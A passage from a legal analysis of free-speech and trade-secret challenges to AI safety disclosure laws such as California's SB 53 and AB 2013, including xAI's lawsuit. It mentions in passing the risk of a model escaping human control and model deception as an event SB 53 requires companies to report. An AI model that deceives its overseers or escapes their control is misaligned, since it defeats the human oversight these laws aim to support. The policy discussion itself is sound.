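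A company challenging SB 53 would probably start with the finding that the reports in *X Corp.* were not commercial speech. A safety plan isn't an advertisement either. The company could add that experts disagree sharply about whether a model could escape human control, and that by explaining how it manages this risk, as the law requires, it would imply that the risk is real. This is a serious argument, but I don't expect it to defeat the whole law.

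A judge who accepted this argument would more likely strike out individual topics, and a company could still have to describe how it secures its model weights.

The freedom that lets Birch write a vague plan also makes the law easier to defend against a free speech challenge. If California required every developer to state that its models might cause mass casualties, it would be compelling an opinion. It would be legally safer to require a developer to pick a test, publish the score that would stop a release, and report the result, because a test score is a fact.

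#### The risk assessment

Requirements to assess risk are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the danger. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were confidential, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and pushed them to censor it. The states therefore cannot assume that requiring companies to summarize risk from internal use is constitutional just because the public never sees the summaries.

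Catastrophic risk assessments differ from the reports in *NetChoice*, which concerned what children might read. A hacking test, for example, measures what a model can do to a computer. But the assessments still mix facts with judgments. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported a success rate in simulated attacks, which is a fact, and concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which is a judgment. A state law would be easier to defend if it required the results and methods but left the conclusion to the company.

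Utah's child protection plan would have been the easiest requirement to challenge, because a company would have had to assess whether a chatbot's conversations could harm minors, which is close to what the Ninth Circuit rejected. Utah could have answered that its bill concerned injury and self-harm rather than offensive content, and that a chatbot's replies are part of a product. Ninth Circuit rulings also do not bind judges in Utah, which is in the Tenth Circuit, or in New York and Illinois.

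#### The incident report

An incident report is the easiest of the three disclosures to defend against a free speech challenge, because the date and a plain description of an incident are facts about the company's own conduct. Employers must already tell the government within eight hours when a worker dies on the job, and nobody seriously considers that forced opinion.

The requirement to explain why an event qualifies is the weak point. To report deception by a model under SB 53, a company must in effect accept that the event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a contestable judgment. A list of specific reportable events would avoid this, because the company would only have to report that one had happened.

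A law requiring post-incident plans could follow the same approach. Requiring a timeline and a list of promised changes should be defensible, but requiring an admission of fault would invite a legal challenge.

### xAI v. Bonta and trade secrets

In late December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training, including its sources and approximate size, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and how the company cleaned it. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague.

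In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that details about training data could be trade secrets in principle. But xAI had not shown that it used unusual data sets or cleaned them in an unusual way, so he could not tell what secret the law would expose. He also rejected the free speech argument at this stage, because the law required information about data sets rather than xAI's opinion of them. xAI could still win with more specific evidence.

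Part of xAI's argument has solid support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A company that identified a trade secret as specific as a recipe would have a much better case than xAI has made so far.

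SB 53 is less vulnerable to trade secret challenges than AB 2013 because it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish and AB 2013 does not. Alder could keep its laboratory problems secret while disclosing that it uses 100 of them and stops at 60. For safety plans, the greater danger is probably that companies will label embarrassing information a trade secret and nobody will check.

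*Monsanto* matters more for incident reports. The company won protection for data it submitted while federal law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted without that promise. If California's legislators ended the public-records exemption for incident reports, a developer could argue that it had relied on the exemption when it filed. The state could reduce the risk of such a claim by publishing only reports filed after the change, or by removing trade secrets from the older ones.

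Congress could also have ended the dispute over AB 2013 by passing the June draft. Saxena reports that Trahan's office listed the law among those the draft would have preempted. The July bill would preempt training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 is mostly about copyright, privacy and the origin of data, so it would probably survive, leaving xAI to fight it in court.
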